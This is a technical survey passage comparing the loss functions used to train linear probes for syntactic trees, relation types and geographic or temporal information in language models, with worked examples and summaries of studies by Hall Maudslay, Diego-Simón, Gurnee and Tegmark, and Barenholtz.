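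*Efficient Structured Surrogate Loss and Regularization in Structured Prediction* (Choi, 2018) compares this approach, called margin rescaling, with slack rescaling, which requires the same gap of 1 for every wrong answer and multiplies any shortfall by the number of errors. For spanning trees, the two losses reach zero under the same conditions, because a tree with k wrong edges differs from the correct tree by k exchanges of a correct edge for a wrong one. If each exchange adds at least 1 to the length, all k add at least k, which is the gap that margin rescaling requires.

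Margin rescaling and slack rescaling differ when the fit is imperfect. Choi gives an example in which one wrong answer scores 10 below the correct one but has an error of 100, while another scores 1 above it and has an error of 2. Margin rescaling gives the first a loss of 90 and the second a loss of 3, so training concentrates on an answer that already scores well below the correct one. Slack rescaling avoids this but is more sensitive to outliers.

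Parsing research offers some evidence that margins help in practice. The network in *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (2016) at first overfitted its training data, and adding a constant to the score of every wrong edge during training helped. But that parser's entire network was trained. A linear probe on frozen representations has far fewer parameters, so it may benefit less.

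### Tree likelihood

The perceptron loss compares the correct tree with one competitor at a time. A tree likelihood compares it with all of them, by giving each tree a probability that falls with its length:

P(T) = exp(−ℓ(T)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−ℓ(T′)) over all trees T′

The loss is −log P(T) = ℓ(T) + log Z. Computing Z directly is impractical because n words have nⁿ⁻² possible trees. The cat sentence has 1,296, and a 25-word sentence has about 10³².

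Ma and Hovy (2017), in *Neural Probabilistic Model for Non-projective MST Parsing*, use Kirchhoff's Matrix-Tree Theorem to avoid summing over every tree. For undirected trees, take an n × n matrix whose off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is −exp(−dᵢⱼ), and whose diagonal entries make each row sum to zero. Deleting one row and the matching column leaves a matrix whose determinant is exactly Z, and computing it takes time that grows with n³. Ma and Hovy use a version for directed trees, with a learned score for each edge in place of a distance.

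For three words in a chain, a–b–c, the true distances are 1, 1 and 2. The correct tree has length 2 and the other two possible trees have length 3, so

P(T) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + 2e⁻³) = 0.58

The loss is 0.55, even though every distance is exactly right. Doubling all the distances raises the correct tree's probability to 0.79 and lowers the loss to 0.24. Once the correct tree is the most probable, increasing the scale keeps lowering the loss, as in logistic regression on separable data, so the loss doesn't determine the values of the distances.

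At B = 0, all the trees are equally likely, so the loss for the cat sentence is log 1,296 = 7.17. Collapsing the points is therefore no longer a perfect solution.

The gradient of this loss depends on the probability that each pair is an edge, which is the total probability of the trees containing it. Increasing the distance of a correct edge with probability 0.7 by a small amount raises the loss by 0.3 times that amount, while the same increase for a wrong pair with probability 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.2 times that amount. Incorrect trees that are almost as short as the correct one therefore influence the fit even when the shortest tree is correct. Researchers still have to run a spanning-tree algorithm to produce a single tree for a new sentence, as *An attentive neural architecture for joint segmentation and parsing* (2017) points out.

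### Choosing a head for each word

A simpler alternative treats each word as a separate classification problem. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained a "head word probe" of this kind on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each word, the probe chooses the head from all the other words and an artificial ROOT, which is the head of the sentence's top word. It minimizes cross-entropy. If nearer words are more probable, the loss for word i is

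−log [exp(−dᵢ,ₕₑₐ𝒹) / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ)]

where d is the plain distance between the mapped points.

This loss needs no tree algorithm, but the predicted heads may not form a tree. If the probe predicts "mat" as the head of "on" and "on" as the head of "mat", the two words form a loop that never reaches ROOT.

This loss also requires different distances than the other losses do. In the cat sentence, "on" is connected to both "sat", its head, and "mat", its dependent. In the true tree, both are at distance 1 from "on", so a probe that reproduced those distances would give them the same probability of being the head of "on". To choose correctly, the probe must place "on" closer to "sat" than to "mat", and "mat" closer to "on" than to "the". Edges therefore have to get longer with each step away from the root, whereas a structural probe is trained to make them all equal.

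A map that isn't a distance can avoid this constraint. In a linear probing test, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, score an arrow from word i to word j as

hᵢᵀUhⱼ + hᵢ·u + hⱼ·v + b

where U, u, v and b are learned. The score from "on" to "mat" can differ from the score from "mat" to "on", so the probe can represent direction without stretching any edges. This probe found the correct head for 85.0% of words with BERT-base. That figure isn't comparable with the UUAS of a distance probe, because the map is more flexible and also combines all the model's layers.

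Ma and Hovy compared cross-entropy for each word with the likelihood of the whole tree in an otherwise identical parser. On the Penn Treebank, the parser found the correct head for 93.77% of words with cross-entropy and 94.88% with tree likelihood. *Headed-Span-Based Projective Dependency Parsing* (2021) similarly found that a margin loss over whole trees worked better than a loss that scores each part of the tree separately. In both cases, however, the loss also shaped the representations, which stay fixed when a probe is trained.

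The choice of a probe's loss changes which models appear to represent syntax best. Across the 32 models, Agarwal and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the scores of the head word probe and those of the structural probe, but a strong one between the scores of the structural probe and the orthogonal probe, which share a distance loss. Other differences could also explain the weaker correlation, since the head word probe also predicts direction, includes punctuation and uses plain instead of squared distances.

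### The comparison in nine languages

The experiment by Hall Maudslay and colleagues isolates the effect of the loss better, because both probes compute distances the same way. They used the last layer of multilingual BERT, a 12-layer version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They took grammatical trees from the Universal Dependencies treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. They cut the larger treebanks to 12,000 sentences, removed sentences with only one word or more than 50 words, and used 80% of the rest for training.

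| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| UUAS | The perceptron probe was better in seven of the nine languages, by 11.1 points in English |
| DSpr | The structural probe was better in all nine |
| DSpr, with distances recomputed from the decoded trees | The mean difference was 0.0006, in favor of the perceptron probe |

BERT's vectors for most of these languages contain more linearly recoverable syntax than the structural probe recovered, as measured by UUAS, but the structural probe recovers more as measured by DSpr. Each probe does better on the score closest to its loss, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues describe as unsurprising.

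The perceptron probe's DSpr was especially low in Japanese and Arabic. Multilingual BERT had more training text for these two than for any of the other languages tested except English, so a weak model is an unlikely explanation. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that sentences in these two treebanks may be longer on average. Longer sentences have a larger share of unconnected word pairs, and the perceptron loss does not determine the exact distances for those pairs, so this explanation fits.

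The researchers used the third score to test that explanation. For each sentence, they decoded a tree from the predicted distances, then replaced those distances with the number of edges between each pair of words in the tree. This nearly closed the gap in Japanese, in Arabic, and in the average over all nine languages. The perceptron probe's low DSpr therefore came mainly from the distances it assigned to unconnected words, and much less from its trees.

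The results cover only one layer of one model from 2018. The English scores also aren't comparable with those of Hewitt and Manning, who used other models, more data and a different annotation scheme.

### Near and far

Hall Maudslay and colleagues explain the split between the scores by noting that, to minimize the perceptron loss, a probe only has to place connected words "near" each other and all other pairs "far" apart. Prim's algorithm then finds the tree. The structural probe also has to put the longer distances in the right order and match their values.

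A ten-word sentence whose tree is a chain shows how far the two losses can differ. Each word shares an edge with the next, so the tree has nine edges, while the sentence has 45 pairs of words. Nine pairs are 1 edge apart, eight are 2 apart, and so on up to one pair that is 9 apart.

In layout A, the squared distance is 1 between neighbors and 2 between all other pairs. If the representations allow it, a linear map can produce this layout by mapping the ten words to vectors of length 1, with an angle of 60° between neighbors and 90° between all other pairs. The gap between the two values is limited, because two words that are each at distance 1 from a third can have a squared distance of at most 4. A distance probe therefore can't output 1 for edges and 10 for all other pairs.

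In layout B, the points form a chain with the correct spacing, but the words in each consecutive pair are swapped, so the order is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9. The squared distance between two words is the number of steps between them along this chain.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edges | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Perceptron loss | 0 | 8 |
| Total distance error | 84 | 40 |
| DSpr over all pairs | 0.70 | 0.78 |
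| DSpr recomputed from the decoded tree | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In layout A, the correct chain has length 9. Any other tree includes at least one edge of length 2, so the correct tree is the shortest and the loss is zero. The margin loss is zero too, because every unconnected pair is exactly 1 further apart than any edge. The distance error comes from the longer distances. A pair k edges apart has an error of k − 2, and there are 10 − k such pairs, so for k from 3 to 9 the errors add up to

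7 + 12 + 15 + 16 + 15 + 12 + 7 = 84

In layout B, the five swapped pairs are still 1 apart, so the shortest tree includes those edges. The other four correct edges, such as the one between words 2 and 3, now have length 3. The correct tree therefore has length 5 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 17. The shortest tree has length 9, so the perceptron loss is 17 − 9 = 8.

Most distances in layout B are still right. Of the four distances between any two swapped pairs, two are correct, one is too long by 2 and one is too short by 2, which gives an error of 4. The five swapped pairs form ten such combinations, so the total error is 10 × 4 = 40.

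The DSpr values in the table are computed by ranking all 45 pairs together. Computing a correlation for each word and then averaging, as Hewitt and Manning do, gives 0.70 for layout A and 0.76 for layout B, so layout B still scores higher.

A distance loss is lower for layout B, while a perceptron loss is lower for layout A. Rescaling layout A doesn't change this, because even the best scale, which doubles all its distances, leaves an error of 67. The conflict arises only when the representations don't allow a perfect fit, because the true distances would bring both losses to zero.

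Recomputing the distances reverses the DSpr ranking. Layout A's decoded tree is correct, so its recomputed distances are perfect. Layout B's distances already match its decoded tree, so they don't change.

In the BERT experiment, recomputing the distances only brought the two probes level, even though the perceptron probe had a higher UUAS. One reason may be that some wrong edges change the distances much more than others. Suppose a probe recovers the ten-word chain except for one edge. If it attaches word 10 to word 8 instead of word 9, the total distance error is 9. If it attaches word 5 to word 10 instead of word 6, it reverses the second half of the chain, and the error is 60. UUAS is 8 out of 9 in both cases. A probe can therefore get more edges right and still have no better distances if its wrong edges are near the middle of the tree.

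### Does a tree loss impose the tree?

A reviewer of the 2020 study objected that a tree loss assumes the words form a tree, so the result cannot show whether the probe found trees in the representations on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues agreed that the concern was valid but replied that it applies equally to the structural probe, which learns from the same trees converted into tables of distances.

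The reply is convincing about the labels, since both probes receive the complete tree of every training sentence. Both also need a spanning-tree algorithm to produce a UUAS. The evidence about the model is how often the predicted edges are correct on new sentences, compared with a suitable baseline. Getting a tree as output is not evidence, because the algorithm returns one for any set of distances, including random ones.

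But the objection does apply to claims about geometry. If distances come from a tree, they satisfy a condition on every four points. There are three ways to split four points into two pairs, and adding the distances within the pairs gives three sums. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, whatever the lengths of the edges. For the first four words of the chain:

| Split | True distances | Layout A |
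|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Layout A has a perfect UUAS but fails the condition, so its distances don't match those in any tree. A high UUAS from a perceptron probe therefore supports the claim that the model's vectors distinguish connected from unconnected words, but not the stronger claim that the mapped words are laid out like a tree. A low distance error on new sentences would support the stronger claim, whichever loss the probe was trained with.

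### How later studies use the two losses

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether both probes rely on the meanings of words. They trained the probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences that kept the same grammar but had invented words in place of many real ones. The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only fixed word vectors and positions. The structural probe also did worse. With BERT, its DSpr lead over a simple baseline of frequent edges shrank from 0.078 to 0.037.

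Both probes therefore depend partly on familiar words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found the strongest effect in the perceptron probe, but they scored that probe only by UUAS and the structural probe only by DSpr. Scoring both probes on both metrics would show whether the tree loss makes a probe more dependent on word meaning or UUAS is more sensitive to it.

Researchers still commonly train probes with distance losses, even when they evaluate them on the edges they recover. For example, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits its probe to tree distances, then computes its measures from the edges of the minimum spanning tree. The evidence from multilingual BERT suggests that a tree loss might recover more of those edges from the same representations.

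*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compares the predicted distance between the same two words across different sentence constructions, so the distance loss suits it better. A perceptron probe could assign almost any distance to two unconnected words without increasing its loss, which would make a difference between constructions hard to interpret.

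## Adding direction and relation type to the objective

A distance probe can show that "cat" and "chases" share an edge, but not which word is the head or what the relation is. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". In both sentences, each noun is one edge from the verb and two edges from the other noun, so a probe that fits the distances perfectly gives the same output for both.

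### What distances leave out

Distance is symmetric, since ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = ‖B(hⱼ − hᵢ)‖². Rotations and reflections also preserve distances, so replacing B with −B reverses the difference vector between every pair of mapped words without changing the loss. A distance loss can therefore determine how far a dependent lies from its head, but not in which direction.

Finding the head of each edge in an undirected dependency tree takes little extra information. Every edge points away from the root, so choosing the root from the sentence's n words determines the direction of all n − 1 edges. Hewitt and Manning used their depth probe to choose the root. Relation types take more information because each edge needs its own label.

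The representations may still contain these relation types. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) used a probe trained only on distances to map heads and dependents, then examined the differences between the mapped vectors. The differences formed clusters that largely matched Universal Dependencies relation labels, and the same relation in several languages fell into the same cluster. The distance loss does not reward this pattern, so it must come from BERT's representations.

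### The Polar Probe for syntax

The Polar Probe adds a term for direction to the structural probe's loss. It minimizes

L_distance + λL_angle

with λ = 10. For an edge e, let sₑ be the head's representation minus the dependent's. The angular term is the average, over pairs of edges e and f from the training sentences, of

[cos(Bsₑ, Bs_f) − m]²

where m is 1 if the two edges have the same relation type and 0 if they don't. The cosine is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The loss therefore favors a map in which all subject edges point the same way, all object edges point the same way, and the two directions are at right angles. With the 37 relation types of Universal Dependencies, a perfect fit would need at least 37 dimensions. The probe worked best with about 128.

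After training, the researchers average the mapped differences for each type to get a prototype vector. For a new edge, they choose the type whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine with the edge, then use the sign of that cosine to identify the head.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probe on English web text, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used AUC to measure how well the cosine between two edges distinguishes same-type pairs from different-type pairs, where type means relation type. AUC is the probability that a random same-type pair has a higher cosine than a random different-type pair, so 50% is chance.

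| Vectors | AUC for relation type |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95% |
| Model's vectors without a probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar Probe on a model with random weights | 50% |

The structural probe did worse than no probe at all. Its loss does not reward keeping information about relation types, and the probe's map evidently lost some of it. The 80% result without a probe probably arises because, as the researchers suggest, words with the same part of speech lie close together. If all determiners are in one region and all nouns in another, the edges between them point in similar directions.

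The angular term did not reduce UUAS. Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that the Polar Probe's accuracy falls more slowly as connected words get further apart in the sentence. The labeled attachment score (LAS) counts an edge as correct only if its head and relation type are also right. The Polar Probe reached an LAS of 70.2% with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama 2 and 60.6% with Mistral. Across the layers of Llama 2, the Polar Probe's LAS was around 90% higher than the structural probe's.

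### Learned prototypes

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to situations that a text describes, such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." The targets are relations between objects or people instead of grammatical relations.

This version learns a prototype pᵣ for each relation type r together with B. For two entities i and j, let δᵢⱼ be the difference between their mapped representations. The angular term is the average, over all relations in a graph and all types r, of

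[cos(δᵢⱼ, pᵣ) − Mᵢⱼᵣ]²

where Mᵢⱼᵣ is 1 if relation r runs from i to j, −1 if it runs from j to i, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prototypes for "right of" and "above" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probe gives a difference of (0.9, 0.3) for a pair in which one object is right of the other. The cosines are 0.95 and 0.32, the targets are 1 and 0, and the average squared error is 0.05.

With the angular term added, the mapped points can still rotate without changing the loss, as they can with a distance loss alone, but the prototypes must rotate with them. Cosines don't depend on length, so only the distance term determines how long the edges are.

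### A rank correlation as a loss

The 2026 probe also has a new distance term, 1 − Ψ, where Ψ is a differentiable version of the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs in a graph. An ordinary Spearman correlation can't guide training because ranks change in jumps. If the predicted distances are 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, raising 1.2 to 1.3 leaves their ranks at 1, 2 and 3, so the gradient is zero.

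Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, replace ranks with soft ranks. Their method has two steps:

1. Divide the values by a constant ε.
2. Find the closest point to the result in the permutahedron, the region that contains every ordering of the ranks 1 to n and all weighted averages of those orderings.

With ε = 1, the three distances have soft ranks of 1.4, 1.6 and 3. Raising the distance of 1.2 to 1.3 changes the first two soft ranks to 1.35 and 1.65, so the gradient is no longer zero. Once neighboring distances are at least ε apart, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks and the gradient is zero again. As ε grows, all three soft ranks approach their average, 2.

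Maximizing a Spearman correlation is equivalent to minimizing the squared error between ranks. Blondel and colleagues used this to train linear models with soft ranks on 21 datasets whose targets are rankings. These models achieved a higher correlation than the same models without soft ranks on 15 datasets, a similar one on four and a lower one on two.

The Polar Probe paper cites this work but calls the operator "Sinkhorn-based". Sinkhorn's algorithm belongs to a different approach, based on optimal transport, and *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) treats the two approaches separately, so it is unclear which operator the probe used. Both approximate the same ranks.

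Like a ranking loss, an exact Spearman correlation doesn't constrain the size of the gaps between values, so predicted distances of 1, 2 and 3 score the same as 1, 50 and 51. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the probe places entities four relations apart twice as far from each other as entities two relations apart. The soft Spearman correlation depends somewhat on scale, because larger gaps bring soft ranks closer to ordinary ranks.

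A Spearman correlation reaches 1 only if pairs with equal true distances also have equal predicted distances, whereas the pairwise ranking loss ignores ties.

### Why the two terms conflict

The angular term pushes all relations of one type to point the same way, while the distance term counts edges regardless of type. The table compares the number of edges between two items with the resulting distances, assuming a perfect angular fit and edges of length 1.

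| Connection between two items | Edges | Plain distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two successive relations of one type | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two successive relations of different types | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Three successive relations of different types | 3 | 1.73 | 3 |
| Same relation to a third item | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In "a friend of the owner of the house", Universal Dependencies attaches "owner" to "friend" and "house" to "owner" with the same relation. If each step is the same unit vector p, "friend" and "house" differ by 2p, so their squared distance is 4, although they are only two edges apart. Squared distances count edges correctly only when the steps are at right angles, and the angular term makes these steps parallel. Unsquared distance gives the correct value here but fails when the relations differ.

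A rank loss only reduces the conflict. It does not require exact values, but two relations of the same type still give a larger distance (2) than three relations of different types (1.73).

Items with the same relation to a third item are a harder case. In "the old grey cat", both adjectives attach to "cat" with the same relation. If both steps have the same direction and length, the adjectives land on the same point, although they are two edges apart. Giving the steps different lengths a and b doesn't solve the problem, because the adjectives are then |a − b| apart, which is less than the longer step. The adjective with the longer step is therefore closer to the other adjective than to "cat", although it is two edges from the other adjective and only one from "cat".

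A probe can compromise by making the two steps less parallel. If both have length 1 and their cosine is c, the squared distance between the adjectives is 2 − 2c. The spanning tree favors the two correct edges only if this exceeds 1, so c must be below 0.5. The angular loss for that pair of edges is then more than 0.25.

In the syntax experiments, UUAS stayed about the same despite this conflict. One likely reason is that the angular term compares edges from many sentences, so pairs that share a head make up a small part of it, and misaligning them adds little to the loss.

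Family trees add another problem, because the order of relations matters in a family but not in vector addition. A person's mother's father is their maternal grandfather and their father's mother is their paternal grandmother, but with one prototype for "mother" and one for "father", both routes end at the same point. A person can also have many siblings, so Diego-Simón and colleagues give the sibling relation no prototype but keep it in the distance term.

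The researchers call family trees and metro maps "non-Euclidean" because no flat layout can represent them exactly. An ordinary grid, which they class as Euclidean, also fails to satisfy both terms of the objective. An object two places right and two places up from another is at least four relations away but only 2.83 grid units away. Two objects three places apart in a row are three relations and 3 units apart, so the pair separated by more relations is closer on the grid. A single line of objects is the simplest case in which both terms can reach their minimum.

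### Results in five domains

The 2026 experiments cover variables ordered by size, objects on a grid, people who follow or help one another, family trees and metro maps. Each description lists the relations in random order and randomly chooses between equivalent wordings, such as "x is greater than z" and "z is less than x". Because the descriptions mention only relations that exist, related entities tend to appear near each other. To prevent the probe from using this proximity, the researchers ended each description with a list of all the entities in a fixed order and took the vectors from that list.

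For each domain and layer, they trained a probe on 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each, then tested it on 50 new graphs. They report two Spearman correlations. The "existence" score correlates predicted and true distances over all pairs, so it does not measure the share of relations recovered. The "type" score correlates the cosines with their correct values of 1, 0 and −1.

In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the existence score peaked at about 0.80 and the type score at about 0.50 to 0.70, around layers 12 to 15. Both scores were close to zero when the model had random weights. They rose as OLMo-7B was trained, and they were higher in larger Pythia models. About 32 dimensions were enough for most of the performance.

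The type score understates how well the probe fits its objective because it includes unrelated pairs, which the angular loss leaves out. In a line of variables, those two steps apart differ by 2p. The cosine between this difference and p is 1, but the correct value is 0 because the text does not relate the two variables directly. For n variables in a line, a probe that satisfies both loss terms perfectly has a type score of √(2/n), which is 0.63 for five variables and 0.53 for seven. A type score of 0.6 can therefore reflect a very good fit, and it isn't comparable with an existence score of 0.6.

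Both scores fell as the number of entities increased. For metro maps and for people who follow or help one another, adding two entities cut the type score by more than half. The scoring rule probably explains only a small part of this, since a perfect fit to a line loses 15% between five and seven variables. Diego-Simón and colleagues point to the rapidly growing number of possible graphs. The conflict between the loss terms may also contribute, because larger graphs have more pairs connected by long or branching paths.

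Metro maps had lower type scores overall, and their scores peaked in later layers. Family trees had fairly high type scores in early layers, probably because first names indicate gender and so help distinguish "mother" from "father". New entity names lowered the scores much more than new wordings for the relations did, but the scores stayed well above the random baseline. Moving the model's representations along the prototypes also changed its answers.

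### Separate losses for edges and labels

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, avoid the conflict by using two maps. Their DepProbe fits a matrix B to tree distances and a separate matrix L to relation labels. In a tree, every word except the root has exactly one head, so the relation type can be a label on the dependent. For a sentence of N words, the label loss is the cross-entropy

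−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | hᵢ)

where rᵢ is the correct relation for word i and the probabilities come from applying softmax to Lhᵢ. The probe labels "cat" as a subject from the vector for "cat" alone, without comparing it with the verb.

Training minimizes the sum of the distance and label losses. Since B affects only the distance loss and L only the label loss, training them separately would give the same best maps. The two maps also use vectors from different layers of multilingual BERT, layer 6 for distances and layer 7 for labels.

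DepProbe also gets direction from the labels. It starts with the word that has the highest probability of being the root, then repeatedly adds the nearest remaining word, with each edge pointing away from the root. Choosing the wrong root reverses every edge on the path between the chosen word and the correct one. In the cat sentence, choosing "mat" instead of "sat" would reverse two of the five edges.

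Across 13 languages, DepProbe found the correct head for 67% of words and both the correct head and relation for 60%. A full parser, which also adjusted BERT's weights, reached 91% and 88% on the same measures. Another probe, which used depth to determine direction, found the correct head for about 3 percentage points more words than DepProbe but did not predict relation types.

DepProbe was good at labeling determiners and other function words, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute to the small set of words that fill these roles. A probe may need little more than the identity of the word "the" to label it a determiner. To check for this, *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) trained DepProbe on multilingual BERT's fixed word vectors as a baseline. Success at labeling subjects is better evidence that the representations include context, because the same noun can be a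 subject in one sentence and an object in another. DepProbe labeled subjects fairly well, but had more trouble with relations between clauses.

A good DepProbe score is evidence that a word's representation contains its grammatical role. It does not show that heads and dependents with the same relation differ in a consistent direction, because the label loss never compares two words. The Polar Probe tests directly for such a direction, and it also works when an item has several relations. In the earlier example, the ball is left of the plane and below the shirt, so a single label for the ball could not describe both relations.

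## When a good score needs only coarse information

A tree loss can reach zero even if the probe's distances only distinguish near from far. Regression and distance losses penalize any deviation from exact values, but a probe can still score well on them with coarse information, such as which country a city is in, if that information accounts for most of the variation in the labels.

### Predicting latitude from the country

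Suppose a dataset has equally many places from three countries, whose mean latitudes are 10, 30 and 50 degrees. Within each country, latitude has a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The variance between countries is (20² + 0² + 20²)/3 = 267, and the variance within them is 4² = 16. If a probe predicts the country's mean for every place, only the variance within countries remains unexplained, so

R² = 1 − 16/(267 + 16) = 0.94

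Yet the probe gives every place in a country the same latitude, so it can't tell the north of the country from the south.

A linear probe can make these predictions even if the model doesn't represent latitude at all. Suppose the model has three perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and adds the direction for a place's country to its representation. The weights

w = 10u₁ + 30u₂ + 50u₃

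then give w·h = 10, 30 or 50. The model supplies only the country, and the latitudes come from the labels used to fit the probe.

Squared error provides little incentive to learn more than the country means. Recovering half of the variance within countries would raise R² only from 0.94 to 0.97. A ranking loss over all pairs puts more weight on order within countries, because about a third of the pairs come from the same country. But Spearman correlation is no better than R² at exposing the problem, because the country means also have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the true latitudes.

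### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted ridge probes to the three sizes of Llama 2. They gave each model the name of a place, person, work or news story and used the vector at the name's last token to predict coordinates or a date. In the largest model, the probe reached an R² of 0.911 on 39,585 places around the world.

They recognized that a sum of country features could produce such a result, so they also fitted probes with one whole country left out of the training data. In the example above, a ridge probe trained without the third country would give u₃ no weight, so it would predict 20 degrees, the average of the remaining labels, for every place in that country.

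They scored this test by proximity error. For a given place, this is the share of places whose predictions lie closer to its correct location than its own prediction does. It is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random predictions. They ran similar tests on states, boroughs and periods of time. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Target | R² | Group left out | Error, group in training | Error, group left out |
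|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubled the error, but the predictions were still much better than random. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong position. Country features that were unrelated to each other could not produce this result. Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak evidence that the model represents location, because features for larger regions could also produce it. For example, a feature shared by Nordic countries would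 lead the probe to place Sweden near Norway and Finland even if it had seen no Swedish places.

The errors for dates barely changed when a century was left out of the training data, but this test is also easier, because most centuries lie between two others that the probe was trained on. If the model represents people from the fifteenth century partly through features they share with people from the fourteenth and sixteenth, a probe will place them between those two groups even if the model has no continuous timeline.

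Gurnee and Tegmark also left out whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, to check whether the probe used separate directions for different types. The error on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. This is evidence against separate directions for cities and lakes, but not against country features, because lakes and cities can be in the same country.

The smaller datasets are more informative about fine detail. Every place in the US dataset is in the same country, so country membership can't explain the R² of 0.864 there, although state membership might explain much of it. Within New York City, R² fell to 0.359, and holding out a borough brought the error close to the random level. Gurnee and Tegmark expected weak results there because many of the places are obscure.

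### Comparing the probe with country means

Two later replications used random splits, so their training and test places came largely from the same countries. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) applied the world probe to models of many sizes. The blog post *there is a globe in your llm* used Llama 3 8B and found an average error of 535 miles, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. The post first excluded about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name, so the model had at least coarse information about the places that remained.

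Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the coarse explanation on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. One baseline predictor was given the correct country and output the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reached an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, higher than any of the Llama 2 probes. The probe on the 7-billion-parameter model had an R² of 0.881, so its squared error was about three to four times that of the baseline. An R² of 0.88 or 0.91 on this dataset therefore can't establish that a model represents anything finer than the country.

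To measure the finer information, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what remained. A probe that predicted only each country's average would score zero on this test. Llama 2 scored between 0.53 and 0.55, or about 30% of the variance within countries. Barenholtz describes the ordering within countries as poor, but a correlation of this size shows that the probe recovers more than which country a place is in.

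The test may also understate what the model represents, because the probe was trained on the full coordinates. For a fixed penalty, the ridge solution is linear in the labels, so a probe fitted to latitude is the sum of two probes, one fitted to the country means and one to the deviations from those means. Errors from the first probe can make the combined predictions inaccurate even when the second predicts the deviations well.

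In the three-country example, suppose the deviation probe makes no errors on new places, while the country probe makes random errors with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The correlation within countries is then 4/√(4² + 4²) = 0.71, although the deviation probe alone would score 1. The overall R² is 0.94, the same as for the probe that captured only the country.

Gurnee and Tegmark's US probes give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted only to US places reached an R² of 0.799, far above the 30% for the world probe. The two figures cover different places, and the model probably saw more text about the US than about most countries. Fitting the world probe to deviations from country means would give a fairer comparison.

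To find out where the information comes from, Barenholtz also replaced the model's vectors with static word vectors, which are the same in every context and summarize which words often appear near each other. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places and people with the same name, did as well as Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death.

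This comparison is more about where the information comes from than how detailed it is, since word associations could in principle contain a precise map, and a complex model could represent only which country each place is in. However, Barenholtz found that Llama 2's advantage over static vectors came mostly from the coarse part of the task, putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

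In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe predicted the coordinates of street intersections in Manhattan from a trained transformer with an R² of 0.988. The same probe reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude on a network with random weights. The untrained network has learned nothing about Manhattan, so the inputs themselves must account for about half of the variance. *Position* (2024) also recovered coordinates from an untrained network, but its data, unlike place names, already included a noisy version of those coordinates.

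Models' answers show a similar loss of detail. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well models connect GPS coordinates with places. The models identified the correct country in 79–82% of cases, the province in 46–52% and the city in 6–9%. A model might represent details that it fails to use in an answer, so these figures don't limit what a probe could recover.

### Syntax and nearby words

In syntax, the coarse information can be the distance between words in the text, as country is in geography. A left-to-right chain, which links each word to the next, has a UUAS of 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, so a probe could reach that score just by detecting which words are adjacent.

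Hewitt and Manning's best UUAS of 82.5% requires more than finding the edges between adjacent words. Even if their probe found all of those edges, the other 33.6 points must come from longer edges, which make up 51.1% of the total. The probe therefore found at least about 66% of the longer edges. This is an average, so the probe could have done much worse on the longest ones.

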